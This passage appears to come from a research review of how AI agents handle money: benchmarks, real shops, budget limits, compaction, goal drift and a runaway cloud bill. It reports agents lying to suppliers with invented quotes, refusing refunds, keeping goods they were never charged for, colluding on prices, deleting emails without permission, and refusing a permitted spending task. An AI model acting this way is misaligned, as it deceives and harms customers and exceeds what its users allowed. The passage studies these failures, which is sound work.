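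The made-up quotes in the emails are good evidence that the agents pay attention to prices. To invent a quote 21% below the real one for a whole list of products, an agent has to find the real prices and calculate from them.

Lying doesn't seem to be necessary for a high score. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied and made more money than each of the three models that lied. Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers and still made less than Opus 5.

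### What the final balance measures

Leaving out refunds and any charge for tokens, the balance after $D$ days is

$$B_D = 500 + \sum_i p_i s_i - \sum_i c_i n_i - 2D$$

where the agent buys $n_i$ units of product $i$ at an average cost of $c_i$ and sells $s_i$ of them at an average price of $p_i$. Cost awareness mainly affects $c_i$, and also $n_i$ if the agent avoids ordering things it can't sell. The other terms depend on choosing popular products, setting good prices and keeping the machine full.

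An agent can therefore overpay and still end with more money than one that buys at a lower price. Suppose one agent buys 4,000 drinks at 1.35 dollars each and sells them all at 2.50, for a profit of 4,600 dollars. Another buys at 1 dollar but lets the machine run empty too often and sells only 3,000, for a profit of 4,500 dollars. The first agent has the higher final balance, although it pays 35% more for every drink.

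The best models also seem to have more to gain from selling than from buying. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy, which no person may have achieved, could make about 63,000 dollars in the year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites this estimate. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is about 26% of that. If it sold goods for twice what it paid, it spent roughly 17,000 dollars on stock, and getting that stock for free would have raised its balance to only about 33,000 dollars. To close the rest of the gap, it would have to sell more or charge more.

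Some of the balance comes from misconduct rather than careful buying. Opus 5.5 refused refunds to customers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it was never charged for. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location, Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, coordinated prices with its rivals and raised the price of bottled water to $3. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

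So the final balance mostly measures general business skill and the ability to keep working sensibly through 3,000 to 6,000 messages. More specific figures would measure cost awareness better, such as what the agent paid compared with the lowest price the supplier would have accepted, how much stock it had left at the end, and how often it sold something below cost. Fable 5.2's 40% premium is one such figure, and it is more informative about the agent's buying than its twelfth place.

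One could also run the same shop twice, with every supplier's prices 30% higher in one run. A cost-aware agent should look harder for other suppliers, order less of what no longer sells at a profit, and probably raise its own prices. The leaderboard can't show whether current agents do this, because it compares all models in the same market.

### Shops with real money

Agents have run real shops as well. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. The agents decide what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. Customers can ask for new items and place custom orders over Slack, a workplace messaging app. An agent can pay Andon Labs to help with ordering and to do physical work such as restocking.

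In Project Vend, Anthropic had a Claude model buy stock and set prices for a shop in its office that sold goods including snacks and tungsten cubes. Anthropic also set up a kiosk in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* with a starting balance of $1,000. One agent ran the kiosk and another acted as chief executive. Futurism recounts that the business ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that these purchases ruined it financially.

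The agent may have paid normal prices for these items. Even so, a games console can be a bad purchase for a small kiosk, because it ties up much of the cash in one item that may never sell. Under the rule above, the agent probably misjudged $q$, the chance of a sale, rather than $c$, so better information about prices wouldn't correct the mistake. The second agent evidently didn't prevent the purchases, but one kiosk is too little evidence to say whether such a supervisor helps in general.

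Customer requests make purchases harder to interpret in real shops than in the simulation. Ordering an unusual item is good business if the customer has agreed to pay more than it costs, but not if the agent orders it at a loss just to be helpful. A list of purchases alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### A 5-dollar gift

In a much smaller experiment that involved no business, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues offered eleven agents a prepaid card with 5 dollars on it. Their paper, *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, was written for SIGBOVIK, a conference for humorous research, but the experiment used real money. The prompt presented the card as a thank-you gift, gave its number and a billing address, and invited the agent to do whatever it wanted with the money, as long as it spent it. The prompt didn't mention charity.

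| Agents | Trials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, in three different interfaces | 3 | All refused |
| Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax 2.5, in command-line harnesses | 3 | All refused |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 | 1 | Refused |
| Codex with GPT-5.3, with a person available to help | 1 | Chose a donation to Wikimedia, which a person then made |
| ChatGPT's browser agent | 3 | One stalled, one donated to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one to Médecins Sans Frontières |

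Seven refusals in eleven trials is 64%, but with so few trials the true rate could be from about 31% to 89%. That range also assumes that the trials are a random sample of agents, which they aren't; three used the same ChatGPT product, for example. The results show that agents can respond to the same offer in very different ways. Only one of the five agents that used OpenAI's models refused, while all six that used other companies' models did.

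That difference may have little to do with the models. ChatGPT's browser agent can open a website and fill in a payment form, whereas an agent in an ordinary chat window may have no way to buy anything. The Codex agent with GPT-5.3 chose a donation and then told the researchers that it couldn't make the payment itself. One refusal also came from a contaminated trial. The researchers had started Claude Code in the folder containing their draft. Claude Code read the draft, guessed that it was part of an experiment, and gave this as one reason for declining.

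Cesarano and colleagues also draw a conclusion from the two donations by ChatGPT's browser agent. With access to its memory of the account's owner, a security researcher, the agent chose a digital rights group and explained that this suited his field. With memory off, it chose a medical charity. The explanation makes it likely that memory affected the choice, but the agent ran only once in each condition and might have chosen differently on a second run with the same memory setting.

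### Refusing to spend and economizing

In all seven refusals, the agents objected to the transaction itself rather than its price, so none is evidence of economizing. They would presumably have refused even a bargain. Gemini replied that an AI can't accept gifts or make purchases. MiniMax concluded that the card was stolen. Claude's browser extension cited a rule against entering card details on websites, even with the user's permission.

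(Refusing may well have been sensible. A message with someone's card number and a request to spend the money quickly looks a lot like fraud.)

The donations aren't evidence of overspending either, because the researchers had asked the agents to spend the money and gave them no reason to save any. Two of the agents showed some awareness of the limit. Both left out an optional extra for the charity's processing fee, and the Codex agent noted that this would keep the total at exactly 5 dollars. But staying within 5 dollars was easy, and the card would have blocked a larger payment.

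Cesarano and colleagues contrast the refusals with Project Vend, in which the same family of models buys stock for a shop. They conclude that the ability to act economically depends on who deploys the model, not on the model itself. The setting does seem to matter a great deal, but the shop agent's job was to buy and sell, while the agents in the experiment received a stranger's card details and no task. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same clear permission to pay and the same payment tools.

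A simulated shop is useful for testing whether an agent that is willing to buy also economizes. Cesarano and colleagues mention one, called ACES, in which agents look at product listings and choose what to buy. In such a shop, researchers could offer the same kettle to half the agents for 30 dollars and to the other half for 40, alongside identical alternatives. If fewer agents choose it at 40 dollars, they are responding to the price. Researchers could then keep the price at 40 dollars and tell agents that their budget is either 35 or 60 dollars. An agent might do well on the first test by comparing the listings, but still buy the 40-dollar kettle on a 35-dollar budget.

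## Whether restraint lasts when no limit is enforced

An agent with a prepaid card may stay within its budget only because the card would decline a larger payment. Without that limit, it might spend much more or carry on as before. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. The nearest evidence comes from a set of reruns without a cut-off and from research on whether agents keep following other kinds of instructions over long runs.

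### Ending enforcement partway through

A direct test could use a series of similar tasks, such as 40 research questions with priced searches. One group of agents would have an enforced limit on every question, and another would never have a limit. A third group, the released agents, would have an enforced limit on the first 20 questions and none on the rest. If $C$ is a group's average spending per question over the last 20, the share of the restraint that lasts is

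$$\rho = \frac{C_{\text{never}} - C_{\text{released}}}{C_{\text{never}} - C_{\text{always}}}$$

Suppose agents that never have a limit spend 30 cents per question, agents that always have one spend 12, and released agents spend 15. Then $\rho$ is (30 − 15)/(30 − 12), or 0.83, so most of the restraint has lasted. If the released agents' spending rises to 27 cents by the last few questions, $\rho$ for those questions is 0.17, and most of the restraint is gone.

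Results from a single long task would be harder to interpret. By the halfway point, agents with a limit have probably read less than agents without one, so they may need to spend more later to catch up.

The researchers would also have to count the purchases that the harness blocked. Suppose agents try to spend 20 cents per question throughout, and the harness blocks 8 cents' worth while it enforces the limit. When enforcement ends, their spending rises from 12 to 20 cents even though they are still trying to spend the same amount.

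Whether an agent can notice that enforcement has ended depends on how the harness enforced the limit. If the harness ends a run at the limit, the agent's context is the same with or without the cut-off until spending passes the limit, so quietly disabling the cut-off can't affect the agent's behaviour before then. If the harness blocks individual calls instead, the agent's history contains rejections, and the agent may discover that enforcement has ended when a call that would put it over the limit goes through.

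It also matters whether the budget is still in force, because the same low spending would have a different explanation in each case.

| Change | Message to the agent | Likely reason for continued low spending |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off removed, budget still stated | None | The agent is following a limit that it has no reason to think is optional |
| Cut-off removed, budget still stated | Nothing will stop it at the limit | The agent follows the limit without the threat of a cut-off |
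| Budget withdrawn | It no longer has a budget | The agent is saving out of habit, or doesn't think more calls are worth their price |
| Budget withdrawn | None; the figure disappears from the prompt | Any of these, or the agent is still relying on the figure in earlier messages |

### When the agent should spend more

An agent that exceeds a stated budget is failing to follow an instruction, but if the user has since withdrawn the budget, they may want the agent to spend more.

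Suppose a correct answer is worth 2 dollars. After a web search, the agent has a 50% chance of being right, and a 40-cent database query would make it certain. The agent can't afford the query on a budget of 20 cents. If the user then removes the budget and the agent still skips the query, it saves 40 cents but loses a dollar of expected value. Repeating a search for information the agent already has, however, is wasteful with or without a budget. A high $\rho$ could therefore reflect good judgment, if the released agents skip repeated searches, or an outdated habit, if they skip useful queries. To distinguish the two, the experiment would need to record what the agents buy as well as how much they spend.

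*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) provides evidence that agents can follow a constraint after it has stopped applying. The agents inherited a memory containing a constraint and could look up only two records before deciding. When a newer record had replaced the constraint, they followed the outdated memory in 116 of 150 episodes, and in 112 of 150 in a version set in procurement.

The agents failed mainly because they did not check the new record. In the first test, all 32 agents that looked it up followed it. The other 118 used their lookups on something else, and only two of them made a decision that fit the new record. When the researchers made sure that the two lookups included the relevant record, the number of correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

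Deleting the constraint from memory wasn't safe either. In 32 of 150 episodes where the constraint still applied, agents without it in memory made decisions that contradicted the record. These constraints came from an inherited memory and were not enforced spending limits, but the results suggest that a user who lifts a budget should tell the agent directly, because changing a figure in a record the agent might never open is unlikely to be enough.

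### Reruns without the cut-off

Sonthalia and colleagues tested what happens when nothing enforces a stated budget. In their experiment with jobs of millions of items, 21 of the 60 runs had ended at the limit of 5 million tokens. They reran all 21 from the beginning with the same settings but without the cut-off. The agents still had the same budget tools and warning that the harness would end the run at the limit, which was no longer true.

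The table shows the largest reported gains and one smaller gain. Each score is the average of two runs, with reruns replacing those that were cut off. The last column compares the new score with the model's score when it answers a sample of the items one at a time.

| Model and job | Original score | Score with reruns | Share of one-at-a-time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extracting product details | 0.184 | 0.386 | 90% |
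| GPT-5.6 Sol, detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, matching products to searches | 0.198 | 0.272 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5, detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 | Over 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score on the first job, but much of the improvement in the table comes from runs that delivered no answers the first time. On the job of detecting AI-written text, a run that delivers nothing scores 0.5, which was GPT-5.6 Sol's original average. One of Opus 5's original runs on that job scored 0.925, so the other must have scored about 0.50.

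After the reruns, 47 of the 60 runs still fell short of what the model could do one item at a time by more than the margin of error, down from 48 originally. Some of the weak results were unrelated to a cut-off. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, twice ran a small off-the-shelf model over all the product listings without training it for the job, and one of those runs had used only 1 million of its 5 million tokens.

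Sonthalia and colleagues don't report how many reruns exceeded the budget or by how much. An agent that finished its last file with 5.1 million tokens and one that used 50 million would look the same in these results. At the list prices in the paper, each additional 5 million tokens on their scale costs at least 25 dollars with Opus 5.

Chance may also explain part of the gains. The researchers repeated only runs that had hit the limit, and eight of those had not produced a complete set of answers. Some of these runs would probably have gone better on a second attempt even with the limit in place. Repeating them under the original limit as well would have shown how much of the improvement came from removing the limit.

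The ablation therefore measures how much the cut-off had hurt the agents' results, which is a different question from that of the experiment described above. No agent had an enforced limit that was later lifted, none learned that the limit was optional, and there was no group without a stated budget. The earlier finding that coding agents used about six times an unenforced token budget has a similar problem, because those agents had not worked under an enforced limit first.

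### A budget can disappear from a long run

A budget may disappear from an agent's context even if nobody withdraws it. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history grows too long, the harness compacts it, replacing it with a summary that the model usually writes itself. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as a routine part of long runs and notes that harnesses often compact well before the context is full.

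Compaction summaries often leave out rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on tasks that take hundreds of thousands of tokens. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild a program from its behaviour and documentation. The opening message gives three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, use the internet or base its own version on the original. On average, the summary left out about one of the three rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

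The first summary seems to be the riskiest. If every compaction independently removed a third of the remaining rules, only about 2% would survive ten of them, whereas about a third did. A rule that gets into the first summary may therefore have a good chance of getting into later ones. (The runs that reached ten compactions may also have differed from the rest, since some models compacted much more often than others.)

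An agent that loses its rules may still do its tasks as well as before. For the two models that can read a million tokens at once, compacting earlier made no measurable difference to task scores. Salle and colleagues explain that the agent's goal doesn't change and its progress is saved in files it can reread, whereas the rules exist only in the context. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A budget is an instruction about how to work, so it may be just as easy to lose, although Salle and colleagues didn't test budgets.

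Losing an instruction can change what an agent does. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message prompted it to continue but did not give it permission to delete anything.

| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
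|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The instruction remained in 25 of the 100 summaries. Of the 75 sessions whose summaries omitted it, 28 had a deletion (37%), compared with two of the other 25 (8%). The sessions came from 20 random starting points, each continued with five different messages, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent sessions would. Still, the difference is large, and the lost instruction is the obvious explanation.

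Repeating the instruction more than halved the number of sessions with deletions, but it did not restore the earlier behaviour. In one example, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails. Similarly, a summary could describe an agent's next step as "buy the premium report", and adding the budget back at the end may not be enough to make the agent reconsider the purchase.

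In a larger test, Wang and colleagues put instructions into long conversations and research sessions, and the summaries kept 17% of them on average. The share kept depended heavily on the length of the history. In one set of agent runs, it was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew towards 100,000. The researchers also built a program that collects the user's constraints separately and adds them after each summary. It preserved more than 90% of the constraints, and agents then followed them in 93% to 96% of test questions.

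A budget meter offers similar protection because the harness keeps adding the current figure after compaction. In the experiment by Sonthalia and colleagues, the agent could also reread its instructions from a file. These designs keep the budget available, but the agent still has to act on it. *Slipstream* cites evidence that models become less accurate as their context grows, even when it still contains all the relevant information. The token meters in earlier experiments did not make coding agents spend less, although the agents could see the figure throughout.

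### Drift, habit and optimism

An agent may also drift from its instructions even when it still has them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this "goal drift" in a simulated investment fund. They told the agent to maximize profits or minimize emissions, while news articles and emails pushed it towards the other goal. All four models they tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted to some extent. Stating the goal more forcefully reduced the drift significantly.

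In this experiment, Arike and colleagues measured how agents allocated a budget. Agents could score worse by being thrifty, because the more forceful instructions were to use the whole quarterly budget, and saving money counted as drift when the agent should have invested it. The results concern whether agents keep to a goal over a long run and don't show whether they become less careful with money.

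Newer models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test over 30 rounds of trading, and every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift. They then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure in the first test, generally continued its drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

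If agents tend to repeat what is in their history, an enforced limit could still reduce spending after it ends, because the agent has a history of small purchases to imitate. An agent that never had a limit may have a history of large ones. By the same reasoning, a few purchases over the limit might lead to more. Compaction would weaken both effects, because it replaces most of the examples with a short summary.

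Menon and colleagues also ran a test that resembles a silent change of budget. After 15 rounds, they changed the goal in the agent's standing instructions from maximizing profits to minimizing emissions, without announcing the change or altering the rest of the history. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal reliably, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch. In a similar experiment on spending, those two might remain frugal only because they were still following the old instructions.

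Some agents recognized a new goal but didn't undo their earlier choices. In another version of the test, the instructions told agents to minimize emissions temporarily and specified when to return to maximizing profits. When they took over after long runs by GPT-4o-mini, most of the newer models put new money into profitable stocks but kept many of the old environmental ones. An agent whose budget has been lifted might similarly buy better sources for new questions without revisiting the questions it had answered cheaply.

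Training might also make restraint last, because it changes the model itself and doesn't rely on a history that compaction can erase. Lamb and colleagues found that trained agents kept to stated budgets more often than a comparison agent, even with the cut-off disabled. One of their methods, Trunc, ended every training attempt at the limit, so its agents went from an enforced limit in training to an unenforced one in testing. The budget was still in their prompts during the tests, so the results don't show what the agents would do if a user withdrew it. They also don't show whether the habit would last through a run long enough to need compaction.

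Optimism, by contrast, weakens restraint, since agents tend to underestimate their remaining costs. Suppose an agent with a stated limit of 50 calls reaches the limit and expects to finish in five more, then makes those five and expects to need another five. Each extension is only a tenth of the budget, but after five extensions the agent has made 75 calls. An enforced limit would have stopped it at 50, so this weakness may become visible only when enforcement ends.

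### A 6,531-dollar cloud bill

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand account of a May 2026 incident that shows how much an agent can spend when nothing effectively limits it. DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise running the kind of technology used on the internet's main routes. On 9 May, an account that described itself as an AI agent asked the network's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. It said its deadline was the following week, when its Amazon Web Services (AWS) access key would expire.

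The agent set up computing infrastructure for the scan on AWS. Lan Tian reports that its operator shut it down after 24 hours and received a bill of $6,531.30. According to Waxell's *AI Agent Cost Controls* (2026), which summarizes the account, the operator noticed the problem from repeated credit card charges. The operator later blamed the agent for deploying the same template many times, which duplicated servers and other services. The operator also said that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894.

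The size of the bill and the reduction are the operator's own claims, and the operator was asking for donations when reporting the bill's size. Lan Tian also describes attempts to mislead the agent and waste its outgoing network traffic, which AWS charges for, so other people may have added to the cost. Waxell sells spending controls for agents and has an interest in making the incident look like a warning, but it acknowledges that nobody outside knows whether the operator had set up spending alerts.

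The incident does not measure restraint. There is no evidence that the agent had a stated budget, so it may have had no limit to comply with, and there is no second agent with a budget to compare it with.

The case does show how quickly spending can grow before the usual alerts go out. AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. If the charges built up evenly over 24 hours, they came to about 272 dollars an hour, or between 2,200 and 3,300 dollars between updates. A cap on the model's tokens wouldn't have counted any of these charges. Even a meter that counted a fixed price for each tool call could have missed most of them, because a server keeps incurring charges after the call that started it.

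The operator said the agent would restart with a restricted AWS key and a limit on its scanning speed. Both measures constrain the agent from outside without giving it a budget to follow.
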